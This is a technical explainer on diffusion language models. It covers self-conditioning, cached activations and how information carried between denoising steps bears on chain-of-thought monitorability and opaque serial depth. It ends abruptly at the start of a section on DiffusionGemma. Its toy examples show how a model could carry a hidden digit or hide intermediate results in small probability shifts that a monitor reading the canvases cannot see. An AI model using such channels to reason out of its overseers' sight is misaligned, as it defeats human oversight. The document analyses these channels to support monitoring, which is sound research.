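# Self-conditioning and cached activations as hidden carryover between denoising steps in diffusion language models

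## What one denoising step hands to the next

A diffusion language model starts from a block of placeholder or random tokens (words or pieces of words) and revises the block over a series of passes until it reads as text. The more familiar autoregressive models write from left to right, one token at a time, and do not revise earlier tokens. The diffusion method was adapted from image generation. *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) traces its use for text from small experiments to models with billions of parameters and a commercial product for writing code, Mercury Coder.

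The canvas is the fixed-length block of tokens that the model revises. In each denoising step, the model makes one pass over the whole canvas, and an updated canvas is then sampled. In the simplest designs, the next step receives only the updated canvas. This is a token-only bottleneck, and saving every canvas gives a complete record of what passed between steps. Many models also pass on carryover, such as the previous step's predictions, hidden vectors, or activations from an earlier pass. Carryover matters for working out how much reasoning a model can do that the canvases don't show. The token-only case is the baseline for judging it.

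### The denoising loop

LLaDA is a diffusion model with eight billion parameters that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. Training works by hiding words. For each piece of text the procedure draws a masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1, replaces each token with a mask symbol $M$ with probability $t$, and trains a Transformer (the network architecture behind nearly all current language models) to predict the originals. The loss counts only the masked positions:

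$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[x_t^i = M]\,\log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean text, $x_t$ is the masked version and $L$ is the length. In LLaDA, every position can draw on every other, whereas an autoregressive model can draw only on tokens to the left of the one it predicts.

To generate an answer, the sampler puts a fully masked canvas after the prompt and loops:

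1. Run the network on the prompt and the canvas. This gives a probability distribution over the vocabulary at every masked position.
2. Choose a token for each masked position. LLaDA takes the most probable one.
3. Put the mask back on some of those positions and keep the tokens at the rest.
4. Run the network again on the result, until no masks remain.

Step 3 needs a rule for how many positions to mask again, and which. When the masking rate drops from $t$ to $s$, the sampler remasks a fraction $s/t$ of its new predictions on average. In principle, it should choose them at random. Nie and colleagues also tried remasking the predictions with the lowest confidence, which is the probability the network gave to the token it chose. For the fine-tuned model, they describe another variant that divides the canvas into blocks and finishes them from left to right.

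With random remasking, and with tokens drawn from the predicted distribution, the rule for a single position $i$ is

$$P(x_s^i = v \mid x_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_t^i = v \neq M \\ s/t & \text{if } x_t^i = M \text{ and } v = M \\ \frac{t-s}{t}\,p_\theta(x_0^i = v \mid x_t) & \text{if } x_t^i = M \text{ and } v \neq M \end{cases}$$

and zero otherwise. The first line is worth noticing: once a token is visible it stays. The other thing to notice is that the right-hand side contains nothing except the current canvas $x_t$ (the prompt is there too, but it never changes). A process whose next state depends on its present state alone is a Markov chain. If we count the noise levels as whole steps from $T$ down to 0, the probability of an entire run is a product of one-step terms:

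$$p_\theta(x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T) = p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)$$

Choosing the masks by confidence carries no extra information from one step to the next. LLaDA computes the confidences afresh at every step from the current canvas, assigns a confidence of 1 to every token that is already visible, and discards the scores once it has chosen the masks. Nie and colleagues show that the correct prediction for a masked token depends on the visible tokens and not on the time $t$, so LLaDA takes no time input.

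Dream, the seven-billion-parameter model of Ye and colleagues, uses the same masked chain but is initialized from the weights of Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model. As in Qwen2.5, the hidden state at position $i$ predicts the token at position $i+1$. The user chooses the number of steps at run time, and more steps generally improve the output but require more computation. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, Ye and colleagues found that Dream was both faster and better than Qwen2.5 7B when it ran for 5 to 20 steps.

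A token-only sampler passes the tokens to the next step and discards everything else the network computed. If the network splits its probability evenly between two words at some position and the sampler masks that position again, the next step sees only a mask and has to work out the split again. The activations in every layer are also lost, since LLaDA as published recomputes them all at each step. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Non-Markovian Discrete Diffusion with Causal Language Models* that passing everything through a single canvas lets early mistakes accumulate, because later steps have little information to correct them with. Self-conditioning, which feeds the previous prediction back in as an extra input, recovers some of the discarded information. Storing activations for reuse avoids computing them again. Both remove the token-only bottleneck, but storing activations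 can do so without changing the model's weights, so whether a model has this bottleneck depends partly on the software that runs it.

### Masks and random tokens

Masks are one of two common kinds of noise. The other replaces a token with a random one from the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues write the two as transition matrices. With probability $\beta_t$ a token changes, and it becomes either the mask symbol (the absorbing kernel, so called because a masked token stays masked while noise is being added) or a uniformly random token (the uniform kernel):

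$$Q_t^{\text{mask}} = (1-\beta_t)I + \beta_t \mathbf{1}e_m^\top \qquad\qquad Q_t^{\text{random}} = (1-\beta_t)I + \beta_t \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top/|V|$$

Here $e_m$ picks out the mask symbol and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts with a canvas of uniformly random tokens. At each step, the sampler draws a candidate for every position. It keeps the candidates where the network's distribution is concentrated on a few options and puts new random tokens where the distribution is spread out. Any token can change at any step, even one that looked settled. Along with the tokens, the model passes a matrix of self-conditioning vectors from each step to the next.

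The kind of noise doesn't affect the Markov property, but it does affect what a person can learn from reading the canvases. A masked canvas shows which positions are still open, while on a random-token canvas, noise looks the same as tokens the model chose, and early canvases are mostly noise. Saving the sampler's keep-or-replace decisions along with the tokens would help an observer tell the two apart.

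### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Interest in token-only bottlenecks comes from an argument about chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) present the argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* as a reason to expect that reading this text can work as a safety measure. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) restate it precisely in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

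Within one pass of a Transformer, information moves from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from a later layer back to an earlier one. A result that first appears in the last layer can therefore be used in further computation only if the model outputs it as a token and receives that token as input on the next pass. A single pass can do a lot of computation in parallel, but only a limited number of steps in sequence. Any task that requires a longer chain of dependent steps has to leave intermediate results in the text, where a monitor can read them.

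Complexity theory gives this some support. Circuits of small depth can compute whatever a Transformer of bounded depth computes in one pass, and under widely believed conjectures, no such circuit can solve certain problems, including planning in Markov decision processes (a standard model of sequential choice under uncertainty). But these theorems are about inputs of unbounded length, so they are limited evidence about a real model on a real prompt. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) calculates that the critical length in one such theorem is about $10^{10^{34.4}}$ tokens for Qwen-7B, a model with 28 layers, while the benchmark prompts in the same study have between a hundred and a thousand. The study therefore uses the theorem as conceptual motivation and hypothesizes that the same bottleneck appears at practical lengths.

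*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) extends its result to diffusion models. If the number of denoising steps grows with the size of the input, the sequence of drafts serves as the chain of thought, and the same theorem covers it. The result also implies that no training method can compress the reasoning for a strongly serial task into a few tokens or a few hidden steps. Carryover therefore does not give a model unlimited hidden reasoning in a handful of passes, but it becomes a concern when something unreadable links many steps.

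### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the argument quantitative by treating the model's computation as a circuit, a network of simple operations joined by wires. Each operation either combines two numbers (add, multiply, take the larger or the smaller) or applies a reasonably well-behaved function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. Operations that run in parallel don't add to the depth, so adding $n$ numbers in pairs takes a depth of about $\log_2 n$.

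Many different circuits compute the same function, so the definition takes the shallowest. For a network $f_\theta$ with $S$ parameters,

$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\;\max_{P \text{ in } C}\;\text{Length}(P)$$

where $C$ ranges over circuits whose size is polynomial in $S$ and $P$ over the paths in each. Without the size limit, a gigantic table of every possible input and its answer would count as a shallow circuit. Nobody knows how to find the true minimum for a real network. What one can do is write down some circuit and count, which gives an upper bound.

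Now join the passes of a whole run into one large circuit, with the outputs of each pass wired to the inputs of the next, and mark certain points as interpretable. The run's inputs and final outputs always count. From each marked point $u$, trace backwards along every path and stop at the first marked point on it. The part of the circuit in between computes some function $f_\theta^u$, and

$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_u\,\text{Depth}(f_\theta^u)$$

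In words, it is the longest stretch of computation between one readable point and the next.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this to text diffusion. If every token on every intermediate canvas counts as interpretable, tracing a token at step $i$ back to interpretable inputs takes only one pass, to the tokens from step $i-1$. A run of $k$ steps then has an opaque depth of $\text{Depth}(f_\theta)$, the same as a run of one step, although its total serial computation is about $k$ times as long. A token-only sampler can therefore do more serial computation by taking more steps, while still producing a readable canvas after every pass.

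If the canvases are unreadable, the trace runs back to the prompt, and the opaque depth is $k$ times that of one pass. Whoever applies the definition must decide whether the canvases are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest either checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the marked points alone, or looking at what training optimised those points to be. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, takes the second approach in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026). The paper accepts outputs that began as imitation of human-understandable material and have not since become a code for something else. It names LLaDA and Dream as token-only models that meet this criterion, so their opaque depth is no higher than that of other models of their scale.

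Sheffield and colleagues have some reservations about their own verdict. They suspect that diffusion models will reason less legibly than autoregressive ones, because the model works on the whole canvas at once and the half-finished states are likely to look garbled. They expect heavy reinforcement learning to make this worse. They also consider an alternative that would require each pass to output only a small amount of text, a token or perhaps a sentence. A model that fills in a large canvas at every step would not meet that requirement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a related worry, that a readable token is a snapshot of the computation rather than an explanation of it. An autoregressive chain of thought is often an explanation too, because it imitates people writing out their reasoning, but a series of half-filled canvases may not be one even at the same opaque depth.

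There is, however, some reason to expect the partly filled canvases of masked models to be legible. They have the same form as the training data, which was human text with some tokens masked, so the network probably learned to treat the visible words as words. But this only supports legibility at the start, and later training could change it. The assumption that the canvases are legible is therefore less certain than the depth result for token-only samplers, which follows from arithmetic.

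### The recomputation test

Applying the definition in full means drawing the circuit for a whole run. The recomputation test is a shorter way to classify a single carried quantity, and consists of working out what it would take to rebuild that quantity from visible tokens. The test is derived here from the definition of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who do not propose it themselves.

Let $c_0, c_1, \dots, c_K$ be the canvases in the order the sampler produces them, and let $h_k$ be anything besides $c_k$ that step $k+1$ receives. Let $D$ be the depth of one forward pass together with its sampling rule. There are three grades of carryover between steps.

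- **Grade 1.** The current canvas is enough: $h_k = g(c_k)$, where $g$ is no deeper than one forward pass. The next step could have worked out $h_k$ from its own input, so nothing is carried.
- **Grade 2.** The current canvas is not enough but the saved earlier ones are: $h_k = g(c_0, \dots, c_k)$, where $g$ is still only about as deep as one forward pass. The model has a memory of things that are no longer on the canvas. It has no longer chain of reasoning.
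- **Grade 3.** Rebuilding $h_k$ requires $h_{k-1}$, which requires $h_{k-2}$, and so on back to the start. The only known way is to replay the steps in order, and the depth grows with the number of steps.

The grades follow from tracing paths backwards. Suppose $h_k$ is unreadable and the network uses it as input at the next step. In grades 1 and 2, any path traced back from $h_k$ reaches a readable canvas within about $D$ operations. The step that uses $h_k$ adds $D$ more, so the opaque depth is at most about $2D$, regardless of the number of steps. In grade 3, the path continues back through every earlier $h$, so by the last of $K$ steps it can be $KD$ operations long.

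"The only known way" needs care, because a program can update a number in a loop even when the number has a much shallower formula. A running total, for example, can be computed by adding up all the terms in pairs. Sheffield and colleagues make the same allowance for Mamba, a kind of language model that usually runs as a step-by-step recurrence but has an equivalent parallel form with only logarithmic extra depth. So a grade 3 result is provisional. It also describes what the design permits, and a model might pass a grade 3 quantity along without using it.

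Grade 2 also depends on somebody having saved the canvases. If the operator keeps only the final text, nobody can read the intermediate tokens afterward.

### A toy sampler

Suppose a canvas has four positions and a run has three steps. The first position holds the digit 7, and the other three start out masked. The task is to double the digit three times, keeping only the last digit each time, which gives 7, 4, 8, 6. Suppose also that the network can do only one doubling per pass, and that each pass has a depth of 100. The one-doubling limit is a stipulation, since multiplying by eight would do all three doublings at once. Shortcuts like this make the true minimum depth hard to find.

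With a token-only bottleneck the canvases are

- $c_0$: 7 _ _ _
- $c_1$: 7 4 _ _
- $c_2$: 7 4 8 _
- $c_3$: 7 4 8 6

The run performs 300 levels of serial computation and produces a new readable digit after every 100. We can then give the last step additional inputs and run the test on each.

The *number of masks left* before the third step is 1. Anyone can count the masks on $c_2$, so this number is grade 1. Checking four positions and adding up the results takes three circuit levels, which lengthens the longest opaque path from 100 to 103.

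Suppose the stored value is the highest confidence so far at the fourth position. If the network's top prediction there had a probability of 0.15 at the first step and 0.12 at the second, the stored value is 0.15. It can't be recovered from $c_2$ alone, because with the 8 in place, a fresh pass gives the 6 a probability of about 0.99. But $c_0$ and $c_1$ are in the log, and running the network on both at the same time and taking the larger of the two confidences gives 0.15. The stored value is therefore grade 2, provided that only the remasking rule uses it.

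The same stored value becomes grade 3 if the network takes it as an input. The confidence at the second step then depends on the value stored after the first, and the confidence at the third depends on the value stored after the second, so they can no longer be computed in parallel.

*A hidden digit.* Let each step pass along one digit in a vector that nobody can read. The first step turns 7 into a hidden 4, the second turns the hidden 4 into a hidden 8, and the third writes 6. Meanwhile the sampler fills the open positions with dots, so the log shows

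- $c_0$: 7 _ _ _
- $c_1$: 7 . _ _
- $c_2$: 7 . . _
- $c_3$: 7 . . 6

Rebuilding the hidden 8 from these canvases requires rebuilding the hidden 4 first. This is grade 3, with an unbroken opaque path of 300. A token-only model could not have produced this log by doubling, because a single pass over "7 . . _" reaches only 4.

| Passed along besides the tokens | Grade | Longest opaque path, 3 steps | Longest opaque path, $K$ steps |
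|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 100 | 100 |
| Number of masks left | 1 | 103 | 103 |
| Highest confidence so far, used only for remasking | 2 | 102 | $100 + \lceil\log_2 K\rceil$ |
| Highest confidence so far, used by the network | 3 | about 300 | about $100K$ |
| Hidden digit | 3 | 300 | $100K$ |

The last column keeps the canvas at four positions. A longer canvas would add a few levels to the count of masks.

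### Step numbers, stored scores and visible histories

Several things that real samplers pass between steps look like carryover and turn out to be harmless by this test.

The step number is the simplest information passed between steps. LLaDA's network never receives it, but the sampler needs it to determine how many tokens to keep. With confidence-based remasking and a canvas of $L$ tokens, exactly $\lfloor L(1-s)\rfloor$ tokens are visible at masking rate $s$, so counting the masks recovers the step number if the canvas has at least as many positions as steps (grade 1). With random remasking, the number of masks varies between runs, so recovering the step number requires counting the saved canvases instead (grade 2). DiffusionGemma also requires counting saved canvases, because it has no masks. Its sampler uses the step number to lower the temperature, which controls how random the sampling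 is, linearly from 0.8 to 0.4. On a fixed schedule, the step number contains nothing the network computed, so it cannot carry hidden information from the network.

A stopping rule can also require carryover between steps. DiffusionGemma normally stops early, once its predictions are confident and have stopped changing, so it has to keep the previous predictions for comparison. In an otherwise token-only model, this carryover would be grade 2, because one pass over the previous canvas recovers those predictions. The rule's outcome is visible anyway, as the number of steps in the run.

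In LLaDA, a token stays fixed once it is unmasked, even if the network gave it low confidence. *MDPO* (2025) proposes Running Confidence Remasking, in which the sampler stores the highest confidence each position has reached so far in the run and uses those scores to decide which positions to mask. The stored scores are carryover because two runs could reach the same canvas with different scores and then mask different positions. The canvas alone is therefore no longer a Markov chain.

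It is still only grade 2, because every score in the record came from one pass over one saved canvas, and the maximum of $K$ numbers takes $\lceil\log_2 K\rceil$ levels. The update is written as a loop, but it is shallow as a circuit. The scores affect later steps only through the choice of masks, which is visible on the next canvas. An auditor could recompute all the scores by running the network on every saved canvas in parallel. As in the toy sampler, also feeding the scores into the network would remove this property, and doing so might take only a small change to the code.

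CaDDi, which Zhang and colleagues built to address accumulating errors, gives each step the earlier canvases as well as the latest one. It predicts a clean text from this whole history, applies fresh noise to the prediction to get the next canvas, and adds that canvas to the history. Because the noise is independent each time, a word hidden on the latest canvas may be visible on an older one. Zhang and colleagues report that CaDDi has lower generative perplexity (a measure of how improbable the generated text is under another language model) than earlier discrete diffusion models.

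By the usual definition, CaDDi is not a Markov chain in the current canvas, and it passes on more than the current tokens, so it counts as carryover. But everything it passes on is tokens that can be read back from the log, so it is grade 2 with almost no recomputation. Each pass does have to process more text. Attention, the operation with which a Transformer combines information across positions, now sums over up to $K$ canvases instead of one, which makes each sum about $\log_2 K$ levels deeper, or four levels for 16 canvases.

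At each denoising step, a variant called CaDDi-AR writes the clean draft one token at a time, each token depending on the ones before it, and only then adds noise. A single step therefore contains a serial chain as long as the text. The chain consists of ordinary tokens and could be perfectly readable, but the noise erases part of it. A log that holds only the noised canvases would miss the erased tokens, and the opaque path between two saved canvases would be up to $L$ passes long instead of one. Saving the clean drafts too shortens that path to a single pass.

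## Self-conditioning, or feeding predictions back into the model

A token-only sampler keeps at most one token from each distribution the network predicts. Self-conditioning feeds the whole distribution back into the network at the next step, so the input for a position that stays masked includes the predicted probabilities of candidate tokens as well as the mask.

Chen, Zhang and Hinton introduced self-conditioning in *Analog Bits* (2022), which writes discrete data as binary digits, treats the digits as real numbers and trains a network to remove Gaussian noise from them. According to *Simple Self-Conditioning Adaptation for Masked Diffusion Models* (Cardei, Ta and Fioretto, 2026), Strudel and colleagues used it for text the same year, adding the noise to token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside a network). According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), CDCD,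 another 2022 model, kept the continuous noise but had the network output token probabilities. Plaid, a later continuous model, used both token probabilities and self-conditioning. Yang, Guo and colleagues rebuilt Plaid with a modern architecture as RePlaid in *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026). CoBit, which Ollu and Komodakis extend in *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026), also uses the binary representation.

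In all of these models, the canvas is a block of real-valued vectors until the end of a run, so self-conditioning adds a second continuous quantity to the one already passed between steps. It makes a bigger difference in a model whose canvas consists of tokens, where the fed-back prediction may be the only continuous quantity passed from one step to the next.

### Training with two passes

Training picks a noise level at random for each example, so there is no previous step to supply a prediction. The usual solution is to make a substitute with an extra pass over the same input. Cardei and colleagues set it out for masked models:

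1. Take a clean text $x_0$, draw a noise level $t$, and corrupt the text to get $x_t$.
2. Run the network on $x_t$ with zeros in place of the fed-back prediction. Call the result $u = f_\theta(x_t, 0)$.
3. Apply a stop-gradient to $u$, so that the training procedure treats it as a fixed number and not as something the weights produced.
4. Run the network on the same $x_t$ again, this time with $u$ as the extra input: $\hat p = f_\theta(x_t, \text{sg}(u))$.
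5. Compute the ordinary loss from $\hat p$ alone and update the weights.

Most recipes do this for only a share of the training examples and run the rest once, with zeros in place of the prediction. The examples with zeros prepare the network for the first denoising step, when there is no prediction to feed back. Cardei and colleagues call a self-conditioning share of 50% the common choice for models trained from scratch and trace it to *Analog Bits*. *PreDiff-LM* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which builds a masked model from GPT-2 weights, also uses 50%, as does the fine-tuning recipe Google DeepMind released with DiffusionGemma. Plaid and RePlaid use 25%.

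The extra pass adds fairly little computation because it needs no gradients. Yang and colleagues put the increase at about 8.3% when 25% of examples use the extra pass. This fits the usual rule that computing gradients takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, which means the extra pass adds a third to the computation for each example that uses it. By the same arithmetic, the increase is about 17% when half of the examples use it and about 33% when all of them do.

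### Sampling reuses the previous prediction

During generation there is a previous step, so the sampler can use its prediction and skip the extra pass. Write $c_k$ for the canvas after step $k$, as before, and $\hat p_k$ for the prediction the network makes during step $k$. Then

$$\hat p_k = f_\theta(c_{k-1}, \hat p_{k-1}), \qquad c_k \sim \text{Step}(c_{k-1}, \hat p_k), \qquad \hat p_0 = 0$$

where Step is whatever rule draws the next canvas. Each step runs the network once, exactly as it would without self-conditioning. Cardei and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both point to this as one of the technique's attractions.

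Self-conditioning does not change the number of passes, but turning a prediction into an input takes some computation when the vocabulary is large. DiffusionGemma has to combine probabilities for about 262,000 tokens at each of 256 positions. This is a major part of its sampling stage, which the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* measures at 3.06 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.56 milliseconds for the autoregressive Gemma 4. A full DiffusionGemma step takes 12.63 milliseconds of GPU time.

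Feeding back the distribution itself, or a vector made from it, is called logit feedback, after the logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. A common choice of vector is the soft embedding, which is the average of the token embeddings weighted by the predicted probabilities:

$$s_i = \sum_{v} \hat p^i(v)\, e_v$$

Here $e_v$ is the embedding of token $v$ and $i$ is the position. If the network is certain of one token, the soft embedding equals that token's embedding. Other models learn a separate matrix for the conversion. This is still a weighted average, but it uses a new learned vector for each token, so the result for a confident prediction can differ from the predicted token's embedding.

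| Model | What goes back into the network | How it enters | Share of training examples with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePlaid (Yang and colleagues) | Soft embedding with 16 dimensions | As an extra input | 25% |
| PreDiff-LM (Yao and colleagues) | Distribution times a learned matrix | Added to the input embeddings | 50% |
| SCMDM (Cardei and colleagues) | Distribution times a learned matrix | Added to the token embeddings, or joined to them and mixed by a learned layer | 100% |
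| DiffusionGemma (*DiffusionGemma Technical Report*) | Soft embedding passed through a small network | Added to the token embeddings | 50% in the released fine-tuning recipe |

### What training and sampling do differently

In training, the fed-back prediction $u$ depends only on the current noisy input. One pass over $x_t$ produces it, so it is grade 1 in the recomputation test: the network receives nothing that it could not have worked out from the canvas in front of it. In sampling, the prediction comes from an earlier canvas and from the prediction before that. Writing out three steps gives

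$$\hat p_3 = f_\theta\big(c_2,\; f_\theta(c_1,\; f_\theta(c_0, 0))\big)$$

Rebuilding $\hat p_3$ from the saved canvases requires first rebuilding $\hat p_1$ and then $\hat p_2$. The passes must run in sequence, which makes self-conditioning grade 3. With the same network and weights, the chain is two passes long in training but as long as the run in sampling.

A smaller difference between training and sampling also matters in masked models. Suppose the network gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4, and the sampler writes 4. At the next step, the canvas shows only the 4, but the fed-back prediction still gives 5 a probability of 0.4. In training, a visible token was already visible during the first pass, so the fed-back prediction contains no record of how close the choice was.

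One explanation for why the network works with an input that was absent from training treats self-conditioning as an unrolled fixed-point iteration. For a given noisy input $x$, the goal is to find a prediction $p$ that the network would return unchanged, so that $p = f_\theta(x, p)$. Training runs two rounds of this iteration, starting from zeros. Sampling runs one round per step, starting from the previous step's prediction, which is a good starting point because $x$ changes only a little between steps.

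The fixed-point picture also helps estimate how long the chain is in practice. Suppose the canvases are held fixed and a small change to the fed-back prediction changes the next prediction by at most $\rho$ times as much. A change made $m$ steps ago then has an effect of at most $\rho^m$ times its original size. With $\rho = 0.5$, less than a thousandth of it remains after ten steps. Such a network would depend very little on its distant past, even though its design allows a chain of any length. To keep a hidden digit over many steps, the network needs some change to the prediction that doesn't shrink from step to step. Only measurements on a particular model can show whether it has one.

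A sampler could also avoid the mismatch by running the network twice at every step, as in training, first with zeros and then with the output of that first pass. Only the canvas would then pass between steps, and the longest opaque path would be two passes regardless of the number of steps. This would double the number of passes, which removes the advantage that made self-conditioning attractive.

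### Why stop-gradient matters

Without the stop-gradient, the derivative of the loss $\ell$ with respect to the weights would have two parts:

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat p}\left(\frac{\partial f_\theta(x_t,u)}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial f_\theta(x_t,u)}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

The left term in the brackets improves how the network uses the prediction it receives. The right term changes the prediction $u$ to make it more useful to the pass that receives it. Stop-gradient removes the right term. Cardei and colleagues say they use it because, without it, the network could lower the loss by shaping the first output to help the second pass, and that output might no longer be a faithful guess at the clean text.

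Suppose the network has computed an intermediate result that has no place in the final text, such as the digit 4 in the doubling task. It could in principle store the result by shifting a little probability to an unrelated word, say an extra 1% on "zebra" at some position. If the next pass could use this to produce a better answer, the full gradient would reinforce this way of storing it. With stop-gradient, training directly rewards a prediction only for being close to the real text, so the extra 1% earns no direct reward.

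This argument, though, covers only how the first pass produces $u$, not how the second pass uses it. The second pass learns to use any helpful information in $u$, including accidental patterns in the low probabilities. Because both passes share weights, an update that improves the second pass also changes the first in ways nobody controls. Those changes could happen to make $u$ more informative, but training does not push them in that direction.

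The share of training examples that receive feedback also matters. At 50%, the loss is computed on a pass with zeros for half of the examples, so training directly improves that pass's predictions. At 100%, the loss is never computed on that pass, and its accuracy depends on earlier training and on the shared weights. The effect is limited because the sampler uses zeros only in the first step, and all later predictions come from passes with feedback, which the loss does cover.

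Reinforcement learning weakens the argument more, because after it, predictions have no longer been trained only to match real text. After supervised training, DiffusionGemma went through a stage in which it generated complete denoising runs, and training both rewarded good results and taught the model to reach them in fewer steps. The distribution that supplies the tokens at one step is also an input to the next, so a reward for the final text influences both uses of the distribution. The reward acts mainly on the tokens, and its effect on the carried vectors is much less direct than that of a gradient running back through them.

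### Does self-conditioning only change the parameterization?

Yang and colleagues state that self-conditioning only changes how the denoiser is parameterized for a given noisy input and noise level. If this held for the whole process, there would be no hidden carryover between steps, because the network would be a different function of the same noisy input.

Plaid and RePlaid train on an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable real text is under the model. The bound assumes a particular way of adding noise and a reverse process in which each state depends on the one before. Yang and colleagues argue that self-conditioning affects neither, so the bound remains valid.

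For the bound, this is right. Evaluating it means taking a real text, adding noise at some level and asking for a prediction. No earlier step exists, so the fed-back estimate has to come from a pass over the same noisy input. The complete denoiser is then

$$F_\theta(x_t) = f_\theta\big(x_t,\, f_\theta(x_t, 0)\big)$$

which is an ordinary function of $x_t$, twice as deep as before. A reverse process built from $F_\theta$ is a Markov chain. It is also the two-pass sampler from above.

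The sampler used in practice differs because it takes the estimate from the previous sampling time, as Yang and colleagues explain. Two runs with the same current state can therefore continue differently if their previous estimates differ. Only the state and the estimate together form a Markov chain. The statement is correct as a defence of the likelihood bound, but it doesn't show that the sampler has no memory.

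Self-conditioning also improved RePlaid's likelihood results, but these gains come from two passes over one input, so they don't measure information carried from one denoising step to the next. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, perplexity (lower is better) fell from 23.6 to 22.1 with self-conditioning. To match the loss of an autoregressive model, RePlaid needed 27 times as much training computation without self-conditioning and 20 times as much with it.

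Testing a model by switching its feedback off can overstate the benefit of self-conditioning, because some of the damage comes from removing an input the network was trained to use. A RePlaid model trained with self-conditioning and evaluated without it had a perplexity of 24.1, worse than the 23.6 of a model that never had it. Disabling the feedback therefore suggests a benefit of 2.0 points, while comparing separately trained models gives 1.5.

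### Adding feedback to masked models

Cardei and colleagues add feedback to masked models that were trained without it. For their method, Self-Conditioned Masked Diffusion Models (SCMDM), they took a masked language model trained on 262 billion tokens of OpenWebText and trained it with feedback on another 3.25 billion, about 1% of the original amount. They gave the comparison model the same extra training without feedback.

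They judged the generated text by generative perplexity, using GPT-2 Large as the other model:

| Denoising steps | Without feedback | With feedback (SCMDM, joined inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4169.20 | 4059.77 |
| 128 | 87.64 | 44.59 |
| 256 | 65.67 | 34.02 |
| 512 | 55.35 | 27.96 |
| 1000 | 42.89 | 23.72 |

The two models are about equally bad with a single step, when there is no earlier prediction to feed back. With feedback, 128 steps give nearly the same perplexity as 1,000 steps without it. A larger model without feedback still had a perplexity of 43.96 at 1,000 steps, so the additional parameters don't explain the difference.

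On real text, the same model's perplexity fell only from 23.73 to 23.10. That test uses a fresh noisy input every time, so it cannot benefit from a longer history. Since the large gain appears only in generation, it probably comes from predictions passed between steps, although better predictions can also add up over a run. It is less clear how much the text improved. When a language model graded the samples from 0 to 100, the average score rose only from 33.1 to 36.5. The variety of tokens in the samples barely changed, so repetition is unlikely to explain their lower perplexity.

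Cardei and colleagues also found that a share of 100% was best for a model that had already been trained. They explain that such a model can already denoise without feedback, so examples with zeros use up training that could go into learning to refine. The text results fit this only partly. If feedback examples were simply more valuable, the results should improve steadily as the share rises. Instead, at 1,000 steps, generative perplexity worsened slightly from 35.49 at a share of 25% to 37.04 at 50% and 38.37 at 75%, then improved sharply to 23.72 at 100%, when no zeros were left. In their DNA experiment, the match to the frequencies of three-letter strings did improve steadily at 128 steps.

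The gains were smaller outside language. With feedback, the average number of valid molecules out of 1,024 generated rose from 594 to 618, but the number of new ones fell from 207 to 180. For small images at 1,000 steps, a standard error score was nearly the same with feedback (37.81) as for a model of at least the same size without it (37.98).

Yao and colleagues report a much larger effect for PreDiff-LM. With half of the tokens masked, removing self-conditioning raised its perplexity from 69.0 to 214.0. They attribute the benefit to better coordination between predictions. A masked model predicts all hidden positions separately, so its choices can contradict one another. Feedback lets the model predict each position using its current guesses at the others, before any of them is final.

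The threefold increase is hard to use as evidence about carryover. It comes from a comparison after 10,000 training steps, whereas the main model trained for 90,000, and a component that speeds up early learning looks more important at that stage than it does later. In the better-trained models of Yang and colleagues and Cardei and colleagues, self-conditioning changed perplexity on real text by about 6% and 3%, respectively. The sampling algorithm that Yao and colleagues print gives the network the prompt, the canvas and the noise level, but no earlier prediction. Run as printed, PreDiff-LM would have a token-only bottleneck even though it was trained with self-conditioning. Whether a sampler carries earlier predictions forward therefore has to be checked in the code that runs the model, because training with self-conditioning doesn't guarantee it.

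Soft masking is a related approach that changes the mask itself. A position that is still open normally gets the same mask embedding $e_M$ as every other open position. With soft masking it gets a blend,

$$(1-\lambda)\,e_M + \lambda \sum_v \hat p^i(v)\,e_v$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much of the previous prediction to include. The canvas in the log shows an ordinary mask, but the network receives a different vector at each masked position. Since its next prediction depends on that vector, soft masking is grade 3 for the same reason as other logit feedback.

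*Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (2026) uses a similar method in a masked model that looks for the two prime factors of a number. The model passes the soft embedding through a small gated network and adds the result to the canvas embeddings, but sets this feedback to zero at the positions that hold the number to be factored. The model has no input for the noise level, so it estimates the run's progress from the pattern of masks and the sharpness of the soft embeddings. Replacing the feedback with zeros in an experiment would therefore remove part of the model's information about its progress as well as the candidate digits.

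### One step of DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma is the best-documented large model with this kind of carryover. Google DeepMind made it by retraining Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive model with 25.2 billion parameters, about 3.8 billion of them active per token. The canvas has 256 tokens. The self-conditioning block has only 7.8 million parameters.

A run begins with a canvas of random tokens and a self-conditioning matrix of zeros, with one row per position. Each step then goes as follows, according to Engels and colleagues and the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*:

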